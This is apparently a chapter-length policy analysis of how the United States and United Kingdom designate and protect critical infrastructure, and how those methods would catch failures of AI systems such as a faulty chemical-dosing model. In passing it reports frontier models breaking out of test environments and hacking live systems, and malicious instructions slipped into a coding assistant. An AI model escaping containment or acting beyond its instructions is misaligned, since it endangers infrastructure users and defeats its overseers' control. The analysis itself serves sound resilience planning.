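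Asking nominators to describe how the plant could fail, instead of what could cause the failure, would reduce this burden. The description "the plant delivers unsafe water and the operators do not notice" covers a hacker, a corroded sensor and an AI model that has drifted. Nominators would still have to think of each way the plant could fail, but there are far fewer of these than causes, much as there are fewer routes of infection than pathogens.

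Nine of 12 CISA officials and all 10 of the infrastructure stakeholders whom GAO asked doubted that the programme was relevant or useful. The stakeholders said that cyber attacks were among the most common threats they faced and that the list did not reflect this. The interviews were few and covered only four sectors, but CISA's own records are consistent with them. Since fiscal 2017, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent in updates in any one year, even though the list affects their grants.

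The scenario requirement may be part of the reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, several states told federal reviewers that they lacked the expertise to write scenarios and model the consequences of a failure. Cost deterred others. Requiring more rigor for each entry can therefore make the list less complete.

GAO recommended that CISA update its process to reflect current threats and try to involve states that had not taken part. CISA reviewed its thresholds and kept them, but its fiscal 2025 guidance lets nominators use scenarios involving cyber-driven events. It also contacted the nonparticipating states and let them simply confirm that nothing on their existing list had gone offline. GAO closed both recommendations because of these changes, but the changes don't show that more states now take part or that anyone finds the list more useful.

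A list that ranks plants one at a time also misses small plants that could fail together. Losing a treatment plant as small as Braham's is very unlikely to count as a regional catastrophe, but the Minnesota attackers hit dozens of water systems at once. If several hundred small utilities used the same AI model to set their chemical doses, a single fault in it could affect more people than the loss of one large plant, yet none of those utilities would be on the list.

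### Fifty-five functions

In April 2019 CISA published a set of National Critical Functions, which are services that government and companies provide between them. CISA defines a function as critical if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. This wording is useful for AI because it includes dysfunction, whereas the 2001 law concerns the incapacity or destruction of an asset. A plant that runs smoothly while sending out badly treated water is neither incapacitated nor destroyed, but it is clearly dysfunctional, as is a model that recommends the wrong dose.

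There are 55 functions in four groups. Nine connect people and machines, for example through the internet. Nine distribute things such as electricity and cargo, 24 manage things such as hazardous materials, and 13 are about supply.

CISA then breaks each function into the systems and assets that deliver it. In GAO's example, the function "supply water" relies on systems such as public water systems, which include assets such as water treatment plants. A planner can also list what a plant needs, including chemicals, people who know how to run it, and electricity, which belongs to another function. If the utility lets AI suggest chemical doses, the planner would also list the model and its supplier. She would include the model because the water supply depends on it, without having to imagine an attack on it.

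If she had done this for every utility in a state, she would also see whether many of them relied on the same supplier. The main advantage of starting from functions is that it gives a planner some chance of finding an unlisted target before it fails, which a list of attackers or large plants cannot do. It also takes a lot of work. CISA calls the process complex and ongoing, and the breakdown of a function can go out of date whenever a utility changes its software.

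CISA used the functions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its analysts drew up a register of risks to infrastructure, organised by what might degrade each function: shortages of materials, shortages of workers, sudden changes in demand, and weaker cyber security. None of these headings is specific to a virus, so a planner could use the same four for a failure that began with an AI system. The loss of manual skills would come under shortages of workers. CISA's analysts already knew what the emergency was, however, an advantage that the planners of the British stockpile lacked.

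Planning by function also changes what a database is for. An asset's importance depends on the emergency, so it makes sense to record anything that might be useful instead of ranking assets in advance. The federal government's Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data is a collection of this kind, with hundreds of map layers that include truck driving schools and cruise ship terminals. Driving schools could matter a lot in a shortage of drivers, even though they look out of place on a list of vital assets. DHS closed the public version of the collection in 2025, which made the data harder for towns and researchers outside government to use.

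GAO found that most of the federal and outside stakeholders it interviewed were uninvolved in the functions framework, unaware of it or unsure of its goals. They did not understand how it related to setting priorities, how it affected their planning, or where their own organisations fitted. CISA officials answered that people with local operational jobs were the least likely to know the functions, which CISA had intended for national risks that cross sectors. That is partly fair, since the operator who found Braham's pump stopped did not need a federal framework. But local staff hold the facts that an analyst needs, such as which model sets the doses at which plant.

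CISA responded by profiling the stakeholders behind each of the 55 functions and setting up groups to advise on them, and GAO closed that recommendation. GAO also asked CISA to write down the framework's goals and how it would reach them. That recommendation was still open in July 2025, six years after CISA published the functions. CISA officials told GAO they were checking the framework against Trump's Executive Order 14239 of March 2025, which moves responsibility for preparedness towards states and local governments and requires DHS to propose changes to the functions.

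The decisions CISA was waiting for then ran late. The order set 2025 deadlines for a new National Resilience Strategy, advice on changing or replacing NSM-22, and a national risk register to guide federal budgets and private investment. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find no public copy of the strategy or the register, and it was not known whether the president had received the advice.

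The order could also change how officials plan. Trump told them to move from an "all-hazards" approach, which prepares infrastructure for any kind of disruption, to a "risk-informed" one. The order does not explain the difference in detail, and it may be small, because all-hazards planners often already consider likelihood. If the new approach means funding protection against the dangers with the firmest estimates, it would disadvantage AI risks that have no record to estimate from.

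Biden had meanwhile partly returned to lists with NSM-22, which directed CISA to identify *systemically important entities*, meaning organisations whose disruption could cause harm that spreads across the country. A company that supplied software to hundreds of small utilities could qualify even if no single utility did. This is probably the best of the American lists for identifying a shared AI supplier, as long as the officials who compile it know who buys from whom.

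### Should AI be the seventeenth sector?

The AI industry shows how something new gets onto these lists, or fails to. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. It defines the sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and run AI systems. That covers companies that build models, *model weights* (the numbers that store what a model has learned), data centres, makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Power plants and fibre cables count only if they were built for AI or have become part of running it.

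CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector, and the group argues that AI passes all of them:

- The sector is a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions.
- Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on the country.
- Existing rules and agencies do not manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

On disruption, the group points to how widely AI is used. In a 2024 survey by the accountants Ernst & Young, 64% of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week. The energy and finance industries rely on it for maintenance and fraud detection. But use is a poor guide to dependence. An office that uses AI every day might lose little if it vanished for a week, and few organisations have tested this by switching it off.

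A better argument is that a handful of companies build the models on which other software depends, so one compromised model could pass its faults to everything built on it. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from taking effect. Physical attacks have happened too, as when Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

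The case that nobody is in charge is also fairly strong. According to the American Security Project, no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response to attacks on data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants an AI sector with a lead agency, a place in the national risk plan, security standards and a duty to report cyber incidents. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the group's report, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice to lead because it already runs eight sectors and can coordinate across departments.

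The main difficulty in making AI its own sector is that similar proposals have been refused. Space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology) were both candidates, but Biden added neither in 2024. Senior officials explained that space was already too much a part of other sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI faces distinctive dangers, such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data, and that space at least had its own regulators. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy but is a weaker answer to the objection to space, because AI is spread through other sectors even more thoroughly than satellites are.

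The group's own analysis of weak points raises a similar doubt. It names electricity transmission as the most vulnerable link for AI in the energy sector, especially the large transformers that feed data centres, which can take months or years to replace. Most data centres have only short-term backup power. In communications, the weak points are the few buildings where many networks meet. The energy and communications sectors already include most of this infrastructure and have lead agencies, though a new sector might bring it together with AI companies.

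Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, agreed in an interview with CyberScoop that frontier models, the most capable ones, would one day count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. But he thought the proposed sector covered many industries, and he expected agencies to fight over who would lead it. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles than before in AI policy under Trump. Hayden had seen the attempt to create a space sector stall because every agency had to agree on an owner.

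Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive the designation eventually. He worried that the existing 16 sectors work so unevenly that telling a new one to copy them would achieve little. He thought every sector would still need to understand how it uses AI and where it depends on it.

Kolasky's point bears on a limit of the proposal. The definition covers AI makers but not their customers, so the agents at DC Water would stay in the water sector. Designation would mostly protect AI from attackers who want to steal, copy or disable it. If a model gives a waterworks the wrong chemical dose, nobody has attacked the model, and the harm falls on the water sector's customers. Designation would therefore help more with unknown threats to AI than with unknown harms caused by AI.

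It would have some use for the second purpose. CyberScoop notes that frontier models have broken out of test environments and hacked live systems, and a lead agency already familiar with the developers could respond faster to the next case. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants CISA and NIST to classify AI systems by how advanced they are, where people use them and how much they could affect health and safety. That work would cover the waterworks, and agencies could do it without creating a sector.

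The Trump administration had left the number of sectors at 16 when CyberScoop reported on the proposal, and has acted on AI by other means. ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call quick meetings about new cyber threats, and Hayden said it also lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The administration could therefore add a large AI developer without deciding which agency is responsible for AI. In April 2026 the White House science office told agencies to work with companies against foreign campaigns to *distil* American models, which means training rival models on the American models' answers.

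The administration mainly treats AI as something to adopt quickly. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using AI whose goals were imperfectly aligned with its users'. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants to use AI to defend infrastructure against hackers. He also urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents that work in critical infrastructure. His advice treats the agents themselves as a possible source of trouble, an idea mostly missing from the debate about a new sector.

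### What CISA can still do

All three answers depend on CISA, which leads eight sectors, compiles the asset list and maintains the functions. According to McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026), the agency has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. In November 2026 the Senate was considering Trump's nominee for director, Michael LoSapio, the head of information security at Palantir.

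The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut CISA from 3,294 full-time employees to 2,324. It would also have cut funding for the work of the National Risk Management Center, the part of CISA that developed the National Critical Functions, from $134 million to $36 million. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would give CISA about $2.6 billion, more than the $2.4 billion requested but less than the $2.9 billion of the year before.

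CISA also wants to recruit general infrastructure experts instead of advisers who each know one sector, according to Geller (2026), *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*. The acting director, Nick Andersen, said he needed people who could "pivot from day to day". This is capabilities-based planning applied to staff, and it has considerable advantages for a small agency facing unknown risks, since a generalist can go wherever the trouble turns out to be. But tracing the function "supply water" down to the software in a treatment plant takes somebody who knows treatment plants. An agency with fewer specialists will probably find it harder to learn what its functions depend on.

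In October 2026 CISA published a strategic plan that runs to 2030. The plan mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. It gives more attention to supply chains, and CISA promises guidance based on data about the outside companies that operators depend on. The brief treatment of AI may matter less than it seems, because most utilities will buy their AI from someone else and a good method for tracing suppliers would find it. It is unclear whether CISA still has enough analysts to do the tracing.

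The White House has set up a separate task force to protect Americans from AI's cyber security risks, and has left CISA out of its public discussions of the group. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Whoever sits on the task force, the people who know most about AI would be in a different organisation from the people who know what a waterworks needs.

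The same division could affect what the government learns from failures. Once the reporting rule takes effect, companies will report cyber incidents to CISA, and these reports could include evidence about causes that nobody had listed. The 2026 budget request would have kept most of the money for collecting the reports but reduced or ended much of CISA's ability to analyse them and share its findings.

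## Choosing what must not fail in the United Kingdom

British officials use a single definition to identify critical national infrastructure (CNI), meaning what the country cannot do without. Each government department applies the definition to its own part of the economy, and most of the results are secret. The method resembles the American functions framework, but it ends in a decision about which particular systems count as CNI.

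### What the definition covers

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on physical and personnel security, gives the official wording on its page *Contact Us* (2025). Infrastructure here means assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, along with "the essential workers that operate and facilitate them". A British planner would therefore list the operator who found Braham's pump stopped, whom the American protection plan leaves out. A piece of infrastructure is critical if its loss or compromise could have either of these results:

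- a major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, allowing for significant economic or social effects;
- a significant impact on national security, on defence or on the functioning of the state.

The services test mentions "integrity" as well as availability, so it covers a waterworks that keeps pumping while an AI model gets the chlorine dose wrong. CISA's wording for its functions also covers this case. The UK test also singles out services that could kill many people if their integrity were compromised.

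NPSA adds that CNI includes some sites that no essential service depends on, such as certain chemical and nuclear sites, because they could endanger the public. So the British list already includes things that are dangerous but not essential, which is roughly how many people see the most capable AI models.

The state test does not require any service to stop. If a spy stole the weights of a model that was very good at finding software flaws, the theft could harm national security even if every tap and cash machine kept working.

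Donnelly (2025), in *The Role of Government*, thinks the breadth is a problem. He sees a list of services whose failure could cost lives as a clear line, and complains that the official advice does not keep to it but also brings in economic and social effects and national security. The formal definition in the Cabinet Office's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans* (2019) was narrower, with only a services test. The wider wording makes it easier for a large company to argue that it belongs on the list. But it seems better for AI, since much of the harm that people fear from AI would not interrupt any service.

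NPSA says there are 13 CNI sectors but lists 14: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, data centres, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. Data centres were added most recently. The list only shows officials where to look, because most of what a sector contains is not CNI. In the food sector, nobody in government would call a village shop critical, but a depot that supplies most of a region's supermarkets might qualify.

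Each sector has a lead department, which decides what in the sector counts as critical national infrastructure and writes a yearly plan for the sector. These plans began as a response to a single threat, the floods of 2007, and the government widened them to all hazards and security threats only in 2015.

### From a function to a place on the list

Until recently departments did not have a common way of collecting the facts. NCSC's *Improving our understanding of Critical National Infrastructure*, a leaflet of April 2023 from the National Cyber Security Centre, describes the one they now have, the Criticalities Process. A department works through five steps:

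1. It maps the essential functions in its sector, such as supplying drinking water.
2. It works out which systems provide each function.
3. It assesses what the failure of each system would do to the sector.
4. It traces the supporting systems, the organisations that run them, and the links between them.
5. It assesses what the failure would do to other sectors.

No step requires anyone to name an attacker or a cause. CISA breaks down its 55 functions in much the same way but compiles its list of assets in a separate programme. In Britain, the department that traces the dependencies also decides what is critical, so it can add a supplier it finds at step four directly to the list.

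Officials can use the Criticality Scale to judge severity. CIPedia's *Criticality Scale*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, lists its three dimensions: effects on essential services, the economy and life. The scale counts economic damage and deaths only when they result from the loss of an essential service. It therefore suits the services test well but barely suits the state test, and it is unclear where the stolen model weights would fall on it.

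Deciding what counts as critical is a matter of judgement. The definition requires a "major" impact on services or a "significant" one on security, but sets no number of people, deaths or pounds, whereas the National Risk Register publishes its bands. The Treasury and the environment department could reasonably interpret "major" differently. The Cabinet Office tries to even out such differences in security and resilience. It asks every lead department the same structured questions so that it can compare sectors, according to *Cyber resilience of the UK’s Critical National Infrastructure (CNI)*, its November 2023 evidence to a parliamentary committee.

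The departments' findings go into a database called the CNI Knowledge Base, which the government was still building when the leaflet came out. Officials can view the country's CNI on a map or as a network with lines joining systems that depend on each other. Only officials with security clearance can use the database. This restriction is understandable, since a chart of everything the country depends on would help an enemy, but it means that a hospital choosing an AI supplier cannot look up how many other hospitals have already chosen the same one.

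### One building with two customers

Suppose a medium-sized data centre holds the patient records of a group of hospitals and runs the payments of a regional bank. The health department starts from the function of hospital care and the Treasury from that of payments, and neither has any reason at first to think about the data centre.

At the third step each department considers a failure lasting, say, three days:

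| What fails | Services | Economy | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Most planned operations in one region stop | Small loss | Some deaths, as doctors cannot see allergies or test results |
| Bank payments | One bank's customers cannot pay or be paid | Large loss | Very little |
| The data centre | Both of the above | Large loss | Some deaths |

Either department might decide that its own system falls short of "major", since the hospitals serve one region and can fall back on paper, and the bank has competitors. The two departments don't write down the same address until the fourth step. At the fifth, someone has to notice that the data centre's failure would be worse than either customer's, and perhaps worse than the two combined. If the hospitals use that bank, they could not pay agency nurses in the same week they needed extra staff. The Knowledge Base would show the data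 centre as one point linked to two sectors and to the substation that powers it.

The officials have found an unlisted target without having to guess what might damage it, but the method has two weaknesses. First, the building matters far less if the hospitals keep a live copy of their records in another city, so its criticality depends on arrangements that its owner may know nothing about. Second, the method works best for systems that fail by stopping. Suppose the hospitals also use an AI model, hosted in the same building, to summarise patients' notes, and after an update it begins to leave out some allergies while the data centre runs perfectly. Officials would have the model on their map only if the hospitals had named it as a supporting system, and a hospital might well regard it as just a feature of its records software.

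### Data centres join the list, and the law follows

On 12 September 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that data centres were now critical national infrastructure (CNI), the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* (2024), explains that the designation covers both the buildings and the cloud companies that use them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

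The designation gave the sector a team of senior officials who would watch for threats, arrange priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and coordinate the emergency services in an incident. If someone attacked a data centre that held critical patient records, the government would step in to make sure the hospitals had contingency plans.

It did not impose duties. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that data centres had never had to meet minimum legal standards for cyber security or resilience. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to address this. The Bill would amend 2018 regulations that, according to a debate published by Westminster Brief, apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure.

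Under the Bill, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee medium and large data centres that serve outside customers, and very large ones that companies run for their own use. Macfarlanes, another law firm, lists the other organisations the Bill would newly regulate: medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT, firms that control 300 megawatts or more of electricity demand, and "critical suppliers", whose compromise could seriously disrupt the economy or society.

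All of them would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. Data centres would also have to tell customers who had probably been harmed, so the hospitals and the bank in the example would hear about a break-in. The duty also covers incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service, so reports could reveal a previously unlisted cause before it did much damage.

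None of this is in force. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even after it passes, many of the reforms will need further regulations, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. More than two years after Kyle's announcement, data centres' critical status still does not bring with it a general legal standard for their security.

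The Bill also decides which data centres to regulate mainly by their capacity, which is a doubtful measure of their importance. In committee, an MP objected that "capacity is not the same as criticality" (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026). A huge site that exists only as a backup may matter less than a small one on which many services depend. Narayan, the minister in charge, accepted that capacity was a proxy but said a small data centre could still come under the rules as a critical supplier.

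That answer is fair if the regulator finds out about the small site. Opposition MPs asked how an operator would know which suppliers to report to the regulator, and how a supplier would know that it might qualify. The minister replied that he had already set out precise tests. Those tests help a regulator judge a supplier it has heard of, but someone has to trace the suppliers first, and the Criticalities Process seems the natural place to get their names.

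Ministers have also added a threat-centric power. Townsend (2026), in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, reports late amendments that would let them restrict technology providers they consider risky. These restrictions would be based on who a supplier is or what it might do, whereas a supplier is designated critical because of how much depends on it.

### Where AI stands

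The UK does not count AI as a sector of its critical national infrastructure (CNI). AI models and AI services have no CNI status of their own, but the data centres and cloud platforms that run them do. A company that trains a model on computers rented from Amazon would benefit from Amazon's protection without having CNI status itself.

An individual AI system could still be CNI because the definition covers systems and processes. For example, the environment department could classify a dosing model as part of a critical waterworks, though outsiders would probably never learn of it. The dangerous-site rule and the state test might each cover a developer whose model would be disastrous in the wrong hands, although the government has not publicly used either in that way.

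Under the Bill, a regulator could also name an AI company as a critical supplier to hospitals or water companies, and the technology secretary could bring new sectors under the rules. The shadow minister on the committee already counted access to large language models among the country's bottlenecks, along with data centres and computing power.

In October 2026, a week after Narayan promised to consider how the Bill could protect essential services from AI that acts beyond its instructions, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how cyber incidents involving AI happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and detailed rules to come later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new clause from the same month as giving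 the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

These powers treat an AI company mainly as a possible source of harm, whereas the American proposal for an AI sector treats it mainly as something to defend. The British emphasis looks more useful for unknown AI risks, because an inspector who tests a model may find a behaviour that no waterworks operator would have thought to list. The breadth of the powers, which worries a foreign company, helps make this possible, since an inspector limited to checking for known dangers would not find new ones.

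### Ordinary parts that become critical

In *The UK will need more than words in this cyber war* (2023), Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, called the official definitions "not fit for purpose" given how complex supply chains had become. A RUSI article of January 2026, introduced in WiredGov's *Mass Criticality* (2026), argues more generally that as digital systems come to depend on each other and on fewer suppliers, more ordinary components become critical, whatever their official status. The definitions still focus mostly on utilities such as power grids and miss many other bottlenecks.

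RUSI's argument starts with a threat, an adversary who wants to hurt the UK without starting a war. Such an adversary will look first for ways to disrupt daily life, and bottlenecks are the easiest targets. But RUSI adds that some bottlenecks are fragile enough to cause serious disruption without an attack. In the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted software at 60% of England's GP practices, according to the figure the government quoted when it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. Designation would have done little to help, because the fault was in a program on the customers' own machines.

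When a list of critical assets is based on thresholds, a product can cross one unnoticed as more organisations come to rely on it. Suppose a company sells AI software that sorts patients' requests for appointments, and each GP practice that buys it has 10,000 patients. A failure would affect 50,000 people if five practices used the software and ten million if a thousand did. If officials drew the line at half a million people, the software would become critical on the day the fiftieth practice signed up. The software itself would not have changed that day, and the practice, the company and the health department would have had no reason to notice. A capacity threshold would not help, since the program might run on a handful of servers.

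So a list of this kind can go out of date through ordinary sales, without any new threat or technology. It can also miss things that a well-known asset depends on. On 20 March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London cut off power to more than 70,000 customers, as Building's *How government is seeking to reduce risk to critical national infrastructure* reports, and Heathrow Airport stayed shut all the next day. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Resilience of the UK's National Infrastructure* says that the fire exposed weaknesses in infrastructure that was not yet officially critical. The Criticalities Process, whose fourth step is meant to trace dependencies like Heathrow's, was two years old by then.

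Lowering the threshold until the list includes the ordinary components would probably fail. America's database of 77,069 assets shows how long such a list can become, and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre would help little if ten thousand companies had it. RUSI's point that more things are becoming critical does not by itself help an official decide which hundred to protect this year.

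It would make more sense to record many suppliers but protect only a few. If departments recorded in the Knowledge Base who buys from whom, officials could periodically recalculate which suppliers had crossed the threshold and update the short list as the market changed. Hospitals, councils and water companies would have to report their software suppliers regularly, including the AI models inside products they bought for other reasons. Many may not know which models those are. Some suppliers will also be abroad. In October 2025 a fault at one of Amazon's data centres in the United States took down online services around the world, and a survey of British buildings would not have revealed that risk. The Bill at least extends regulators' powers to companies established overseas that provide essential services in the UK.

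### The gaps that Parliament has heard about

CNI status does not always bring legal duties, and ministers have known this for years. The Cabinet Office told the committee in 2023 that "some gaps remain" and that it was looking for ways to bring every private CNI operator under cyber regulation. Food is one of the 14 CNI sectors, but the 2018 regulations do not cover it. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through British supermarkets.

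The state itself is a larger gap. Government is a CNI sector, and the functioning of the state is half of the definition of CNI, yet the Bill would regulate government data centres and leave out most of the public sector. When the opposition raised this in committee, Narayan answered that the public sector should get on with fixing its security without waiting for a law. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that Michael Brunton-Spall, of the Government Cyber Unit, told the Lords committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". The committee called the Bill's requirements a useful baseline but said its scope was limited. In October the Lords had defeated the government twice over the Bill, once to require regular reviews of whether it was working.

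Elections are another example. A proposal in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a debate of June 2026, would make running them an essential service, with a threshold that would cover any electoral register of more than 50,000 entries. Elections are central to the functioning of the state, yet an AI system could corrupt a register without disrupting any utility.

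Health is a CNI sector, but the committee considered the status of blood, medicines and medical equipment within it less clearly defined. The UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics, and its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. A survey of hospitals and their computers would miss this dependence on imports, but an official who started from the function of treating infections and kept asking what it needed would find it fairly quickly.

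The committee also thought that most existing plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and overlook emergencies that set each other off. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) recommends legal duties for businesses essential to national resilience, and regular stress tests across sectors. A stress test can reveal a dependency that nobody reported. If the hospitals in the example switched off their data centre for a morning, they would learn what else stopped, including anything they had forgotten was running there.

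## Setting limits on failure and preparing to run cut off

A hospital that switched off its data centre for a morning would learn what stopped working, but it would still have to decide how long it could do without those systems. An engineer choosing between one backup generator and three needs a figure, not just the requirement that power "must not fail". Regulators and engineers in finance, water, electricity and nuclear power have turned that requirement into time limits, equipment and rehearsed procedures, most of which do not specify the cause of the failure.

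### A limit in hours

British financial regulators have the most developed version of this approach. PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* describes a call that a Bank of England official imagined getting from the head of a payments firm whose critical systems were down. The caller did not yet know whether the cause was a cyber attack, the weather or something else. The firm could still know how long it had before the outage became dangerous if it had worked that out beforehand.

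Two regulators make the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, looks after the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets. A firm has to do four things:

1. Name its *important business services*, a fairly short list of things it does for people outside the firm. Payroll does not count as one, though it may support one.
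2. Set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the longest or largest disruption it will accept.
3. Map the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that each service needs, including whatever suppliers provide.
4. Test whether it could stay within the tolerance during "severe but plausible" disruption.

Firms had to set their tolerances by March 2022 and be able to stay within them by March 2025. When setting a tolerance, a firm must assume that the disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. The first three steps are therefore fully asset-centric, because firms can complete them without thinking of a threat.

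### One bank's payments

A hypothetical medium-sized bank names "sending customers' payments" as an important service. Using a method the authority suggests, its staff assume that the service has stopped, judge the harm, and then assume that it stays down for longer. They assume the outage begins at 9 a.m. on the last Friday of the month, when wages and house purchases go through, because the limit has to hold at the busiest times.

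| Outage | Harm to customers | Danger to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Most people can wait | Very little |
| 6 hours | House purchases start to collapse and small firms miss payroll | Complaints and bad publicity |
| 10 hours | Payments miss the day they were due | Business customers start moving their money |
| 24 hours | People without savings cannot buy food | The bank's survival is in doubt |

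The bank sets a limit of six hours to protect customers and ten hours to protect itself, and designs its systems to meet the six-hour limit. It may add a limit on volume, such as never running below half its normal capacity for more than a day. The whole financial system also has a limit. In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee decided that the system should be able to make payments on the day they are due, and it revised that limit two years later.

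Next the bank maps what a payment depends on. Suppose an outside company's AI model screens every payment for fraud. In the authority's example, a trade cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it, so the clearance counts as part of the service. By the same reasoning, the fraud model belongs on the bank's map. If the supplier fails, the bank still has to meet its six-hour limit.

The bank then tests itself against two disruptions, with these invented timings in hours:

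| Stage | Cloud provider goes down | Account records corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 0.5 | 2 |
| Decide what to do | 0.5 | 1 |
| Restore the service | 2, at a standby data centre | 6, from a protected backup |
| Check that the records are right | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 13 |

It passes the first test and fails the second by seven hours. A faster backup would help, but the bank might do better with a bare-bones system that sends only wages and house payments, using the previous night's balances. This system would be ready two hours after the decision to use it, which would bring the most urgent payments back in five hours. The bank could also lend money to customers who are stuck, which would reduce the harm without restoring anything. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists this kind of help among the lessons of a 2022 exercise in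 which payment data became unreliable.

The rules deal well with failures that nobody notices, the kind that caused trouble for the plan for safe water. The authority considers a service to be outside its tolerance if it keeps running with insufficient integrity. It also accepts that a firm may do less harm by suspending a service than by continuing it with data it cannot trust. So if the fraud model began blocking one in twenty honest payments at midnight and staff noticed at eight the next morning, the bank could already have used up its six hours. For an AI system, shortening the time in the first row of the table may help more than shortening the time in the third.

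The limit applies to each disruption separately, however often disruptions happen. A bank whose payments failed for five hours every month would stay within its tolerance each time, but its customers would have good reason to leave.

### How threats come back in

Planners have to consider threats again at the fourth step, because they must decide what is plausible. The Prudential Regulation Authority suggests starting from past incidents and near misses, at the firm itself or in other industries and countries. This is sensible for power cuts but much less helpful for a kind of AI failure that has never happened. The authority also does not expect firms to stay within their limits in every case. It says some could not, for example, if they lost power, transport or telecommunications.

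A firm can avoid part of the difficulty by defining a test by what is missing. The authority suggests making tests harder by taking away more resources, or taking one away for longer. A firm can test losing its fraud model for three days without inventing a story about hackers. It can also test a fraud model that gives wrong but plausible results without inventing a cause, but that test is harder to stage, and somebody has to think of it.

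What counts as plausible also changes. In *Operational resilience* (2026), a review of firms' self-assessments, the FCA told firms to consider events like the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare. Bailey (2026), writing as governor of the Bank of England to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, argued that frontier AI will make cyber attacks faster and more complex, and so raises the standard for a "severe but plausible" scenario. He also expected that if AI finds far more flaws in software, firms will have to repair and test their systems much faster, and that hurried repairs will cause outages.

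The Bank is therefore considering whether to expect more of the most important systems, such as a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service, or the ability to rebuild from scratch in an isolated environment. The stand-in facility would work even if nobody had listed the cause of the failure, provided it did not share the faulty component with the main system.

There is still little evidence that all this works. The FCA found that firms had invested in protected backups, standby data centres and new processing centres, and were testing suppliers more rigorously. But according to the law firm Covington (2026), the same review found that some firms had stated they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this sufficiently, and that their boards had approved the statement.

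### Cut the cable and keep going

While a bank plans to recover within hours, CISA wants operators of physical infrastructure to plan for weeks or months with no outside help. In May 2026 it launched CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure), guidance modelled on Australian advice from 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators should assume that in a conflict, outside connections such as telecoms, the internet, vendors and service providers will be unreliable, and intruders will already have some access to the network that runs their equipment.

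Two objectives follow from that assumption. *Isolation* means disconnecting the vital equipment and continuing to run it. *Recovery* means repairing or replacing whatever the intruders have damaged, perhaps while the equipment is still disconnected. To prepare for recovery, CISA wants operators to document how their systems work, keep backups and practise swapping components or switching to manual control.

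Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published a detailed guide to isolation with allied agencies, including ones from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand (Plumb, 2026). The guide came out in the same week as the attacks on Minnesota's water systems.

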